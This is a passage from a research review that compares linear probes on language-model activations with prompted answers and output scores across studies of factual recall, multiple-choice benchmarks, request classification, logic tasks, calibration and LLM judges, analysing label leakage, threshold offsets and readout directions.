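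A more serious possibility is that the probe learned what a database entry looks like. Every positive training example matched the database's wording, while the negatives came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce odd or malformed text. In the test, the researchers inserted the database's answer whenever the model had not produced it. A probe that scores clean, official-looking names higher would therefore have an advantage on the questions behind the 9% figure.

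This is probably not the whole explanation, because a list of 200 candidates should also contain many well-formed names of the wrong people. A text encoder trained on the same pairs would show how well a classifier can do from wording alone, but Gekhman and colleagues compare the probe only with the model's own scores.

Halving the training set to 1,000 questions barely changed the probe's performance, so the probe seems to have learned a fairly simple rule. It may be reading a direction for correctness that the model already has, or it may be picking up a simple cue in the wording. There is good evidence of a gap between the probe and the output scores, since it appears in three models and four relations. The size of the gap is less certain, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled answers and the output scores used no labels.

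### Multiple-choice questions

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two probes on the same activation, taken just before the model answers. The knowledge probe predicts which option is correct, and the prediction probe predicts which option the model will choose. The prediction probes were often more than 90% accurate, so any difference between the two probes reflects a linearly detectable difference between the correct answers and the model's choices.

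The knowledge probe's lead over the model's own choice varied greatly between benchmarks. GSM8K contains school math problems, and BBQ tests whether models rely on stereotypes.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B answers | Probe's lead in points | Llama-3.1-8B answers | Probe's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, science | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
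| MMLU, social sciences | 78.8% | +0.2 | 74.0% | −0.6 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9% | +2.6 | 58.6% | +3.4 |
| GSM8K | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| BBQ, religion | 79.6% | +0.7 | 67.6% | +10.6 |
| BBQ, age | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |

On most exam questions, then, the probe recovers almost no knowledge that is missing from the model's answer. The gap may be smaller than the one Gekhman and colleagues found on facts because a multiple-choice question shows the model the correct answer, so the model doesn't have to produce it. Exam facts are also probably better known than the spouses of minor celebrities.

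The large leads are on benchmarks with their own conventions about what counts as correct. In about half of the BBQ questions, the correct option is "undetermined", because the text doesn't say who did what. Llama chose this option in 13% to 27% of cases, while the probe chose it in 38% to 51%. The probe is trained on labels that show how often "undetermined" is correct, but the prompted model doesn't get this information. A fairer baseline would add a few examples to the prompt or use the same labels to adjust the score of that option.

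TruthfulQA may have a similar problem. Its wrong options are often popular misconceptions, and a classifier trained on labeled examples can learn that the less exciting answer tends to be correct. When Park and colleagues applied probes trained on one benchmark to another, most brought little or no benefit, except between some similar tasks. Probes that read a general signal for the correct answer should have transferred better.

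Park and colleagues nevertheless argue that the models have knowledge they fail to use, and they support this with an intervention called KAPPA. It changes the activation h as little as possible to a new activation h′ for which

(prediction probe's scores at h′) = (knowledge probe's scores at h).

If the knowledge probe's top answer is option B and the model is about to choose option C, KAPPA moves the activation until the prediction probe predicts B. In its best setting, it raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the knowledge probe's 76.3%. This improvement doesn't show that the model already had the knowledge, because KAPPA steers the model toward the answers of a probe trained on labels. Accuracy would rise in the same way if that probe had learned a convention of the benchmark.

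The probe's lead was smaller in larger models from the same family. On TruthfulQA, it was 22 points in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 14 points in the 14-billion-parameter version.

For mathematics, the format of the question mattered far more than the choice between a probe and an answer. Park and colleagues also removed the options and let Qwen2.5-7B write freely, with another model judging the results:

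| Benchmark | Choosing an option | Probe | Writing freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.8% | 50.3% | 91.6% |
| BBQ, age | 83.2% | 92.5% | 89.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 80.1% | 41.7% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because a model answering freely has no options to choose from and its answer needs a judge. But free answering beats the probe by 41 points on GSM8K, which is too large a gap to attribute to grading. A model that can write out its steps computes things that are not yet in the activation before its first word, so a probe at that position cannot read them. On TruthfulQA, answering freely lowers performance, which fits the idea that the difficulty there is resisting a popular answer rather than working one out.

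### Sorting requests by what they need

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can tell what kind of help a request needs before an assistant chooses a tool. They labelled each request by whether the answer needs outside information (Source), whether the request requires calculation or comparison (Transformation), and whether it changes something, such as a booking (World Effect). These three binary labels give eight classes.

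They trained a probe for each label on 1,600 requests, using the activation at the end of the prompt, and tested it on 920 others. The competing prompt explained the categories and gave four worked examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Label | Probe | Four-shot prompt | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 97.3% | 78.8% | 18.5 |
| Transformation | 97.3% | 88.8% | 8.5 |
| World Effect | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.2 |
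| All three correct | 94.0% | 68.0% | 26.0 |

The 26-point gap in getting all three labels right results from smaller gaps on the individual labels, which compound. If errors on the three labels were independent, the prompt would get all three right in 0.788 × 0.888 × 0.980 = 69% of cases, almost exactly the observed figure. In the other three models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, the gap was between 25 and 38 points.

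Almost all of the difference is in Source and Transformation. For World Effect, the researchers used a simple rule that only the verbs in the request count, so "find a hotel" is labelled as having no effect even if the user means to book one. The prompt included this rule, and the model applied it nearly as well as the probe did. Source is much vaguer because it depends partly on whether a model could answer from memory. A model might understand the request and still draw that line in a different place from the researchers, while the probe learns where they drew it from 1,600 labels.

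The text-only baselines support this reading. A classifier that uses no language model, just counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, scored 86.0% on all three labels with the same training data. That is 18 points above Llama's four-shot prompt, so a researcher could get 18 of the 26 points from the labels and text alone, which leaves 8 for the activations. For Mistral, where the prompt reached 54.4%, the text classifier accounts for 32 of the 38 points.

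The activations do contain information that the text classifiers miss. Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests with misleading cues, such as one that mentions a report titled "Current Stock" but also gives the number the user wants. The text classifiers got all three labels right for 36% to 39% of these requests, compared with 60% for the Llama probe. Choo and colleagues compared the probe with prompting only on the main test set, so it is unclear whether the misleading cues would reduce prompting's accuracy as much.

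Choo and colleagues point out that the probe learned from labels while the prompt was fixed, and that other prompts or some training might lead the models to express the same categories. Their evidence shows that these models, given this prompt, classify requests much worse than a trained probe does, but it doesn't show that the models had already computed the correct categories without outputting them.

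### A weak model with a probe against a strong model with a prompt

McGovern and colleagues' study of parallels in Augustine's sermons has the largest gap between probing and prompting. On Llama-3.2-1B, a small neural network probe scored 0.93 and a linear probe scored 0.91, while prompting the same model scored 0.18.

Training on labels explains little of this lead, since measuring the similarity between two lines' activations, with no training, gave 0.89. Position may explain much more, because parallel lines tend to be close together and a model's activations for neighbouring lines may be similar for reasons that have little to do with rhetoric.

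The prompt was also hard for a small model, which had to score 20 candidates from 0 to 10, explain its top three choices and put everything in a fixed format. It scored the parallel line above the non-parallel one in only 47% of comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. The 8-billion-parameter model did no better. But a model that can't handle the format could produce useless scores like these even if it has learned something about rhetoric.

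Two closed models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.90 and 0.91 with the same kind of prompt, about as well as the probes on the small model. McGovern and colleagues take this to confirm that the small models fail to use what they encode, but the larger models may simply understand rhetoric better. Either way, the scores show that a prompt can be enough for the task.

Probing had no advantage over prompting on their other task, which was to find stories that illustrate the same proverb, such as two stories about people who become stronger through hardship. Both methods scored about 0.35 with the 1-billion-parameter model. The prompted scores again ordered pairs of stories no better than guessing, so the tie is not evidence that the model contains much information about the stories.

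GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.82 on the stories by prompting alone. Prompting a stronger model is therefore a better way to find similar stories than probing a weak one, but it doesn't show what the weak model has learned.

### Reading a number and computing one

Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025), in *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, compared probing and prompting on numbers instead of categories. They gave five models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, the data for classic planning puzzles and asked for properties of each puzzle. The puzzles included packing items into bins and colouring the nodes of a network so that neighbours differ.

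Some of these properties are written in the text. One network file begins with its counts of 100 nodes and 1,902 edges, so the number of nodes needs no calculation. The density, the share of possible connections that exist, has to be calculated from those counts as 2 × 1,902 / (100 × 99) = 0.384. Finding the largest number of connections at any node requires going through the whole list of edges.

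Direct questions recovered the stated values almost perfectly, even from the smaller models, which leaves a probe almost no room to do better. A probe could easily do worse, because a regression has to reconstruct an exact number from a compressed summary of the final layer, while the model can copy it from the text.

Direct questions did much worse on properties that require calculation. Overall, Da Ros and colleagues report a consistent gap between what they could decode from the activations and what the models answered. The gap was smaller in larger models but never disappeared.

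However, the prompts made calculation difficult. They prohibited code, and the standard version allowed the Llama models only 64 tokens, too few to work through hundreds of numbers. When another version asked for two to four sentences of reasoning first, the 70-billion-parameter model gave better answers on every kind of property, but the 3-billion-parameter model gave worse ones. The two models trained for reasoning often declined to give a value for the hardest properties, so a low score for them can mean caution instead of error.

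A probe can also predict a computed property without the model having computed it. If the dense networks in a dataset also tend to be the large ones, an activation that reflects size will help to predict density. Da Ros and colleagues warn about such correlations and do not claim that the models calculate the properties internally. When the data are in a standard format, neither probing nor prompting makes much sense for finding these properties, since a short script computes them exactly within milliseconds. The activations were more useful for predicting which algorithm would solve a puzzle best, where they did about as well as expert-designed features.

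### The comparisons side by side

In the table, a positive gap means the probe scored higher. The scores for sermons and stories are mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Study and task | Prompt or output baseline | Probe | Gap | Labels for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues: ranking answers to factual questions, three models | Best of two likelihoods and P(True) without examples | Higher K in all 12 combinations | +40% (relative) | One correct and one wrong answer to each of 2,000 questions |
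| The same study: choosing one of 1,000 answers | Greedy answer, 21.2% | 23.7% | +2.5 points | The same |
| Park and colleagues: MMLU science and technology, Qwen2.5-7B | Choosing an option, 65.2% | 65.4% | +0.2 points | Correct options from the same benchmark |
| The same study: TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B | Choosing an option, 58.8% | 80.1% | +21.3 points | The same |
| The same study: GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | Writing freely, 91.6% | 50.3%, with options | −41.3 points | The same |
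| Choo and colleagues: sorting requests, Llama-3.1-8B | Four-shot prompt, 68.0% | 94.0% | +26.0 points | 1,600 requests with three labels each |
| McGovern and colleagues: parallel lines in sermons, Llama-3.2-1B | Scoring 20 candidates, 0.18 | 0.91 (linear), 0.93 (neural network) | +0.73 to +0.75 | Marked parallels from the same 80 sermons |
| The same study: parallel lines, stronger model prompted | GPT-5.2, 0.90 | 0.91 to 0.93, on the 1B model | +0.01 to +0.03 | The same |
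| The same study: similar stories, Llama-3.2-1B | Scoring 20 candidates, 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | Stories grouped by proverb |
| The same study: similar stories, stronger model prompted | GPT-5.2, 0.82 | 0.35, on the 1B model | −0.47 | The same |
| Da Ros and colleagues: numbers stated in a puzzle's data, five models | Direct question, nearly perfect | Almost no room to improve | At most slightly positive | Correct values for a few hundred puzzles of each kind |

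## Where the correct verdict is lost between hidden state and answer

When a probe beats a prompt, we learn that the model's answers lack some information, but not where it was lost. The verdict may never have reached the scores for YES and NO, or it may have reached them but the model used the wrong threshold to choose between the two answers. A researcher can correct the threshold without looking at the activations. Villuri and colleagues separated these possibilities by measuring how well they could read the verdict at each step from activation to answer.

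### From activation to margin to answer

In their logic task, the model answers with a single word, YES or NO. The logit margin, as before, is m = u·h, where h is the model's final activation at the end of the prompt and u is the output matrix's row for YES minus its row for NO. Under forced choice, the model answers YES when m is above zero, because YES then has the higher score. The softmax doesn't change the answer, because with only two tokens it gives P(YES) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which is above one half exactly when m is above zero.

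Information about whether a conclusion is valid can be lost, but not gained, in going from h to the margin to the answer. The margin can be computed from h, and its sign gives the answer, so any prediction of validity made from a later stage can also be made from an earlier one. The best possible prediction from h is therefore at least as good as the best one from the margin, which is at least as good as the best one from the answer.

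This argument concerns the best possible predictions from the final activation. A real probe, fitted on limited labels, can do worse than the margin. The probe on the 0.6-billion-parameter model also reads layer 18 at the answer token, which the model processes only after choosing its answer. (The token was YES in every trial, so it couldn't give the verdict away.) The argument therefore doesn't guarantee the lead over the margin that Villuri and colleagues measured for the probe.

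They distinguish three cases in which the answers say nothing about validity:

| Case | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What should repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is misplaced | High | High | One number that moves the threshold, or a prompt with the same effect |
| The readout direction misses the verdict | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| There is no verdict to read | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Nothing |

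A model that hasn't computed a verdict by the end of the prompt may still reach one by writing out its reasoning, as Qwen2.5-7B did on school mathematics problems, so "nothing" is too strong for the last row.

### A threshold in the wrong place

The 0.6-billion-parameter model mostly fits the first row. It answered YES on all 1,200 trials, although its margin had an AUC of 0.887 and the probe had an AUC of 0.964. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If the margins followed a normal distribution, only about two in a million would fall below zero, so we would expect the model to answer YES every time.

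Five invented margins show how the repair works:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 4.5 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| valid | 6 | YES | 1.5 | YES |
| valid | 5 | YES | 0.5 | YES |
| invalid | 4 | YES | −0.5 | NO |
| valid | 3 | YES | −1.5 | NO |
| invalid | 2 | YES | −2.5 | NO |

The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the threshold offset is 2.8 standard deviations. At first, three of the five answers are correct, and subtracting 4.5 from every margin raises that to four. The AUC stays at 5/6 because the order doesn't change. No cutoff gets all five right, because one invalid conclusion has a higher margin than one valid conclusion, and only a different direction could reverse their order.

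For the real model, the fitted cutoff was 2.93, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for YES. Only a YES probability above that level indicates a valid conclusion. Using this cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to the 81.0% mentioned earlier.

No cutoff on the margin would do much better than this. The average margins of valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart, and for two equally large normal groups with that separation, the best cutoff classifies 80.5% correctly. The probe's direction separated the groups by 2.28 standard deviations, so the model's own readout direction achieved about 75% of the probe's separation. The direction was therefore a smaller problem than the threshold. In the 4-billion-parameter model, both directions separated the groups by 3.74 standard deviations.

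### What worked examples and rewording change

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect as moving the cutoff. Villuri and colleagues compared the margins of the same 1,120 trials with and without the examples. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, so nearly half of the answers became NO, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The examples also reordered the trials somewhat (the rank correlation was 0.79), but the new order was barely better at separating valid from invalid conclusions, with the AUC rising from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples seem to have changed when the model says YES much more than how well it checks a conclusion.

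When the model could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering, it reached 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8% and higher than any cutoff on its original margins could achieve. The extra tokens probably let it compute something new, although Villuri and colleagues do not determine the mechanism.

They also tested five models with three phrasings of the question, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options, 120 combinations in all. In the 90 combinations whose labels were meaningful words, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance however good the model's ranking was. Some of this relationship is inevitable, because a large enough offset makes the model give the same answer every time. But the wording could also have changed the ranking, and its effect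 there was much smaller. Within each model, AUC varied between one half and one eighth as much as accuracy.

The other 30 combinations used arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 on these combinations, so it ranked nearly every pair backwards. No cutoff can fix a reversed ranking, and accuracy after correction was about 50%. Reversing the margin's sign would give an AUC of 0.97 without access to the activations, but a researcher would need a few labels to know the sign was wrong. The three cases don't cover this failure.

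A fitted cutoff is also specific to its prompt. When Villuri and colleagues applied a cutoff from one phrasing to another, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the phrasings had similar offsets, but only 63% to 75% if the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

The offset doesn't seem to come from training the model to please users. The 0.6-billion-parameter model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before instruction tuning, while the 4-billion-parameter model had almost none.

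### Correcting the bias from outputs alone

Researchers were correcting biased answers well before they connected this bias with probing. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that reordering the examples in a sentiment prompt could move GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. GPT-3 was biased towards answers that were frequent in the prompt, close to its end or common in the training text. This bias mostly shifted all the probabilities in one direction, so with one prompt, counting a review as positive only when "Positive" had a probability above 0.68 gave 94% accuracy.

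To estimate the shift without labels, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A". In one example, GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. They then divided each answer's probability by its value for "N/A". If GPT-3 gives a review a 60% probability of being positive, the scores become 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the answer changes to negative. This moves the cutoff for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618. Across their tasks, the method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

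It failed on the logic task, where accuracy reached only 55.9% and the estimated offset varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a similar failure on tasks that compare two texts. If both texts are "N/A", a model may answer that one follows from the other because they match. The same could happen with premises and a conclusion. The median cutoff, which worked as well as the fitted one, avoids the problem by using the margins of real trials.

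### What remains for the probe

In larger models, the threshold was in about the right place and the probe had little left to add:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 95% interval for the lead | 0.057 to 0.096 | 0.001 to 0.019 | 0.000 to 0.019 |

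The probe's lead shrinks partly because it can't beat a margin score of 0.980 by more than 0.020. In the smallest model, the margin puts 11.3% of valid–invalid pairs in the wrong order, and the probe cuts that share by about two thirds. In the largest, the margin misorders 2.0% of pairs and the probe cuts that by about 40%, though the interval allows for almost no improvement. The probe's advantage has therefore shrunk less in relative terms than the table suggests.

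The 4-billion-parameter model answered 82 of 1,200 trials incorrectly in free text, and the probe was right on 52 of those (63.4%). The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 93.2% for the model, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 trials that the model got right. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would therefore give a net gain of 22 correct answers.

The ant-on-a-grid task shows what the measurements look like when there is little or nothing to find. The 0.6-billion-parameter model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, its margin had an AUC of 0.538, and a probe trained on 1,600 trials reached 0.581. These low scores are a useful check that the method does not find hidden knowledge everywhere. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This gap is the clearest sign in these experiments that the readout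 direction can miss part of a verdict, although the verdict itself was weak.

### A readout direction that misses the verdict

A stronger example comes from models early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model also has to learn its output matrix. The paper tests Pythia, a family of open models with public copies from many stages of training, on sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are" rather than "is".

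After 512 training steps, about 0.4% of training, a probe on the final activations of the 6.9-billion-parameter model could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between the two verb forms was at chance. He and colleagues then kept the activations fixed and replaced the output matrix with those from other stages of training. Even the best of the intermediate matrices did no better than chance. The activations encoded whether the subject was singular or plural, but the difference between the output matrix's rows for the two verb forms didn't align with the direction that encoded it.

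However, they score the readout by accuracy, and a model that always preferred the more common verb form would also score at chance on balanced sentences. An offset could therefore explain part of the gap, and the AUC of the margin would show how much.

In small models that He and colleagues trained, raising only the output matrix's learning rate closed a similar gap between the probes and the models' choices sooner, with little effect on the final loss. This is good evidence that a model can represent something before it can express it. The lag was largest early in training, and on several tasks the models' choices later caught up with the probes. The finding is therefore weak evidence about finished models, but it matters a great deal for studies that use only a model's answers to determine when it acquired an ability.

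### When the model writes its own conclusion

Villuri and colleagues began with a more common design, in which the model writes a conclusion and a probe predicts whether it is correct. Two large language models judged the conclusions and agreed on 99% to 100% of them.

The researchers compared the probes, which had seemed to work, with ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. With the judges' labels and a strict definition of correctness, these features reached an AUC of 0.947 on the 4-billion-parameter model's answers, while the probes reached 0.818. Adding the activations to the features brought no improvement. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so many of the errors were visible in the text.

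The probes came closer to the visible features when labels were based on keyword matching, scoring 0.856 against 0.870. But keyword matching depends on what the answer looks like, so any activation that reflects the answer's appearance will help predict those labels. Before the model had written anything, four measures of the problem's difficulty, such as the number of premises, also predicted correctness better than any probe. The activations may contain more than this, but this design can't reveal it.

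### Gaps that a threshold does not explain

The evidence for the threshold account comes from one preprint, which covers two constructed tasks in English and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues also didn't intervene on the activations to change the threshold. The account may not apply to gaps that arise in other ways.

A constant offset in the scores can't by itself explain the 40% gap in factual knowledge, because Gekhman and colleagues rank answers to the same question, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. An offset could change the ranking only if it differed between answers, for example because the model gives higher scores to common names.

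Sorting user requests is a better candidate. A model that requires more evidence than the researchers do before it labels a request as needing outside information would have this kind of offset. Fitting a cutoff to the margin for each label would be an easy way to test this.

Multiple-choice questions are harder to assess because each option can have its own offset. Park and colleagues favour an explanation based on directions. The directions of their knowledge and prediction probes were 60° to 80° apart in the middle layers and nearly perpendicular in later ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the angle was also larger on benchmarks where the knowledge probe and the model disagreed more often. But some of this correlation comes from the training labels, because the knowledge probe is trained on the correct options and the prediction probe on the model's choices, and these differ more when the model is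 wrong more often.

They also found that their intervention, KAPPA, doesn't act mainly along the directions that set the scores of the option symbols, so it does more than shift those scores. Such a shift might still produce a similar improvement, but they didn't compare KAPPA with a method that corrects the cutoff for each option.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, report a gap that nobody has yet tested for an offset. They gave five model variants multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. Probes detected the planted error with an AUC above 0.98, while no reported measure of the model's uncertainty exceeded 0.70. But those measures reflect how unsure the model is about its next words. The right baseline would be the model's margin when asked "Is there a mistake above?"

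Goel and colleagues' probes were also near chance at predicting which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer. A probe that detects errors almost perfectly gives nearly every corrupted problem a high score, so the score may be of little use for predicting which of those problems the model will still get right.

### Confidence, and errors in different places

An earlier study, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked at individual questions instead of averages. Liu and colleagues compared probes with the probabilities that two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, gave to each answer, and they named three kinds of disagreement:

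- Confabulation: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- "Deception": the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They keep the quotation marks because they don't claim that the model intends anything.
- Heterogeneity: the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.

For GPT-J, the accuracies were:

| Questions | Model's answer | Probe | Both combined |
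|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes/no questions from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, true and false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Confident contradictions were common only on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. Calibration here means that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. When the probe was unsure, it was right slightly more often than the model, which was often confidently wrong.

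A badly misplaced threshold would also produce an accuracy of 50.4% on CREAK. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per dataset and think better prompts could change the pattern substantially, especially on CREAK. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Much of the probe's advantage on SciQ and CREAK may therefore come from its training labels.

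The combined method averages the two probabilities, with a weight chosen on 500 other questions. It beat the probe in four of six comparisons, most clearly on SciQ. The model's outputs therefore contained information that the fitted probe had missed, so a probe's score shouldn't count as a measure of all the information in a model.

### Separate directions for knowing and saying

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) applied a similar idea to mathematics problems, some of which have no solution. The problems came from ReliableMath, a benchmark with 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, which lack necessary information or contain a contradiction. While a model wrote its solution, one probe predicted whether the problem was solvable (knowledge) and another predicted whether the model treated it as solvable (verbalization).

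Across seven models, the knowledge probes had AUCs of 0.655 to 0.872, and the verbalization probes had AUCs of 0.831 to 0.937. The two probes' directions partly overlapped, with cosine similarities of 0.255 to 0.647. The verbalization probes had an easier task because they could use what the model had already written.

Prompts that warned of unsolvable problems made the models invent fewer solutions. In Gemma-4-31B, the strongest general warning changed the verbalization probe's prediction alone in 55.2% of cases and the knowledge probe's alone in 8.4%. Xiros and colleagues conclude that the warning changes what models say much more than what they know. Worked examples had a similar effect on the logic task, where they moved the threshold but left the ranking nearly the same.

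But this result is partly due to how the probes were trained. Xiros and colleagues fitted both probes on activations from all the prompts together. A problem's true solvability is the same under every prompt, so the knowledge probe learns to give the same output regardless of the prompt. The verbalization probe learns to predict the model's verdict, which does change with the prompt, so its output changes too.

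Steering is a more direct test, and its results depended on the model. In Qwen3-4B, pushing the activations along the two directions together made the model reject more of the unsolvable problems, but it also made the model reject up to about 60% to 80% of the solvable ones, compared with 1% normally. Applying the push only where the knowledge probe indicated an unsolvable problem avoided most of these wrong rejections. In Gemma and Llama, the same pushes changed the probes' readings but had no measurable effect on how often the models rejected a problem. The directions therefore predict the verdict in those two models, but steering gave no evidence that they control it.

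## Probes for judging which of two texts is better

Deciding which of two summaries is more coherent is partly a matter of taste, unlike most of the questions in the previous sections, which had right answers. Developers need thousands of such judgements to compare and train models, but human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often ask a language model instead. In this practice, called LLM-as-a-judge, the model either picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer.

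Many language models used as judges are known to favour answers in a particular position, such as first, and many favour longer answers. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) lists other cues that shift judges' scores, such as the text's supposed author, a claim that other people approve of it, and an emotional tone. If such cues affect the verdict more than they affect the rest of the model's activations, a probe might agree with human raters better than the verdict does.

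"Preference" here means agreement with those raters, not the model's own choices.

### One comparison with two endings

Maiya and colleagues show the model two texts, labelled Choice 1 and Choice 2, and ask, for example, which is more coherent. They then supply the answer themselves, once as "the more coherent summary is Choice 1" and once ending in "Choice 2". As with their true/false pairs, they centre the activations at the final token, here taken after the last layer. The probability that Choice 1 is better is then

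P = σ(w·(h₁ − h₂)),

where h₁ and h₂ are the centred activations and σ is the sigmoid. The supervised probe gets w from logistic regression on human labels, and the label-free probe uses the first principal component of the differences.

The experiments used 15 chat models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families. MT-Bench supplied pairs of chatbot answers, labeled by the majority vote of a human panel. The text-quality tests used news summaries from NEWSROOM and SummEval and short stories from HANNA. The common-sense tests involved choosing the more sensible story ending (ROCStories), the more sensible answer to a question about time (MCTACO) or the correct order of two events (CaTeRS).

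On MT-Bench, both probes beat prompting, with F1 scores of about 0.8. F1 combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of positive cases found. On the other six datasets, the label-free probe beat zero-shot prompting for every model except the smallest Qwen. The label-free probe on a small model almost always beat prompting on much larger models from the same family. The label-free probe's lead is a stronger result than most leads over prompting in this field, because neither method learned from labels.

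### What the prompted judge could not do

The prompted baseline compared the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the texts. Suppose a judge gives the first position a probability of 0.9 when text A is there and 0.7 when text B is there. It picks the first text both times, but A's average probability is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6, so the averaged verdict is A. A constant bias towards the first position raises that position's logit margin by the same amount in both orders, so it can't change the averaged verdict. A threshold offset explained most of the gap on the logic task, but it can't explain the probes' lead here unless it varies from pair to pair, as a bias towards long answers does.

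However, the judge had to decide immediately, without writing any reasoning. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, measured how much reasoning helps three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.8 times the computation. Showing the model seven worked examples added only 4.5 points and took about eight times the computation. On the hardest chat comparisons, reasoning raised accuracy from 60.1% to 78.8%. It also reduced position bias. The model gave the same verdict 91% of the time when the answers changed order, up from 83% without reasoning.

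Reasoning doesn't always give the best results. On safety questions, the same model scored 95.3% with a written rubric but only 87.7% with reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) finds that reasoning helps most when a judge has to check steps, as in mathematics and code, and that it can hurt by bringing in irrelevant considerations. It might therefore help less in judging a summary's coherence than in checking a proof.

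The study by Maiya and colleagues is good evidence that probes beat a quick verdict from the same model. It does not show that probes beat a judge that reasons first, and because its models are from 2024, it provides little evidence about current frontier models.

### A direction that hardly depends on the training data

Maiya and colleagues also trained probes for Llama 3.1 70B on each of the six datasets and tested them on the other five. The F1 scores follow a pattern that averages would hide:

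| Test data | Label-free probes, any training set | Supervised probes trained on ROCStories or MCTACO | Supervised probes trained on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.63–0.65 |
| SummEval | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.58–0.66 |
| HANNA | 0.70–0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59–0.67 |
| ROCStories | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99 | 0.71–0.87 |
| MCTACO | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.67–0.79 |
| CaTeRS | 0.78 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.62–0.75 |

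The label-free probes' scores depend almost entirely on the test data. A probe fitted to news summaries scores 0.99 on story endings, and so does one fitted to questions about time. This is consistent with all six label-free probes finding roughly the same direction, and most pairs of their directions did have an absolute cosine similarity above 0.7. The signs varied, as they generally do for label-free probes.

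Supervised probes mostly transferred worse than label-free ones. Maiya and colleagues suggest that training on labels makes a probe rely more on features of one task and less on the direction shared across tasks. But the supervised probes trained on ROCStories and MCTACO transferred as well as the label-free ones. On these two datasets, the shared direction already matches nearly all the labels, so training on them changes the probe little. Ratings of coherence or surprise are noisier, and a probe with thousands of weights can easily fit the noise.

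It is less clear what the shared direction represents. To test whether the models use it, Maiya and colleagues removed it from the last token's activation at every layer with

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w,

and then asked for verdicts on MT-Bench as usual. Across five models, F1 changed by between −0.01 and +0.03, and removing the supervised direction made just as little difference. Other directions may carry the same information. Another possibility they raise is that the probe reads the model's reaction to an answer that is already on the page, which may differ from the process by which it chooses one. A general signal that an answer fits the question would also explain why the topic of the training data hardly matters.

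### Probes against fine-tuned judges

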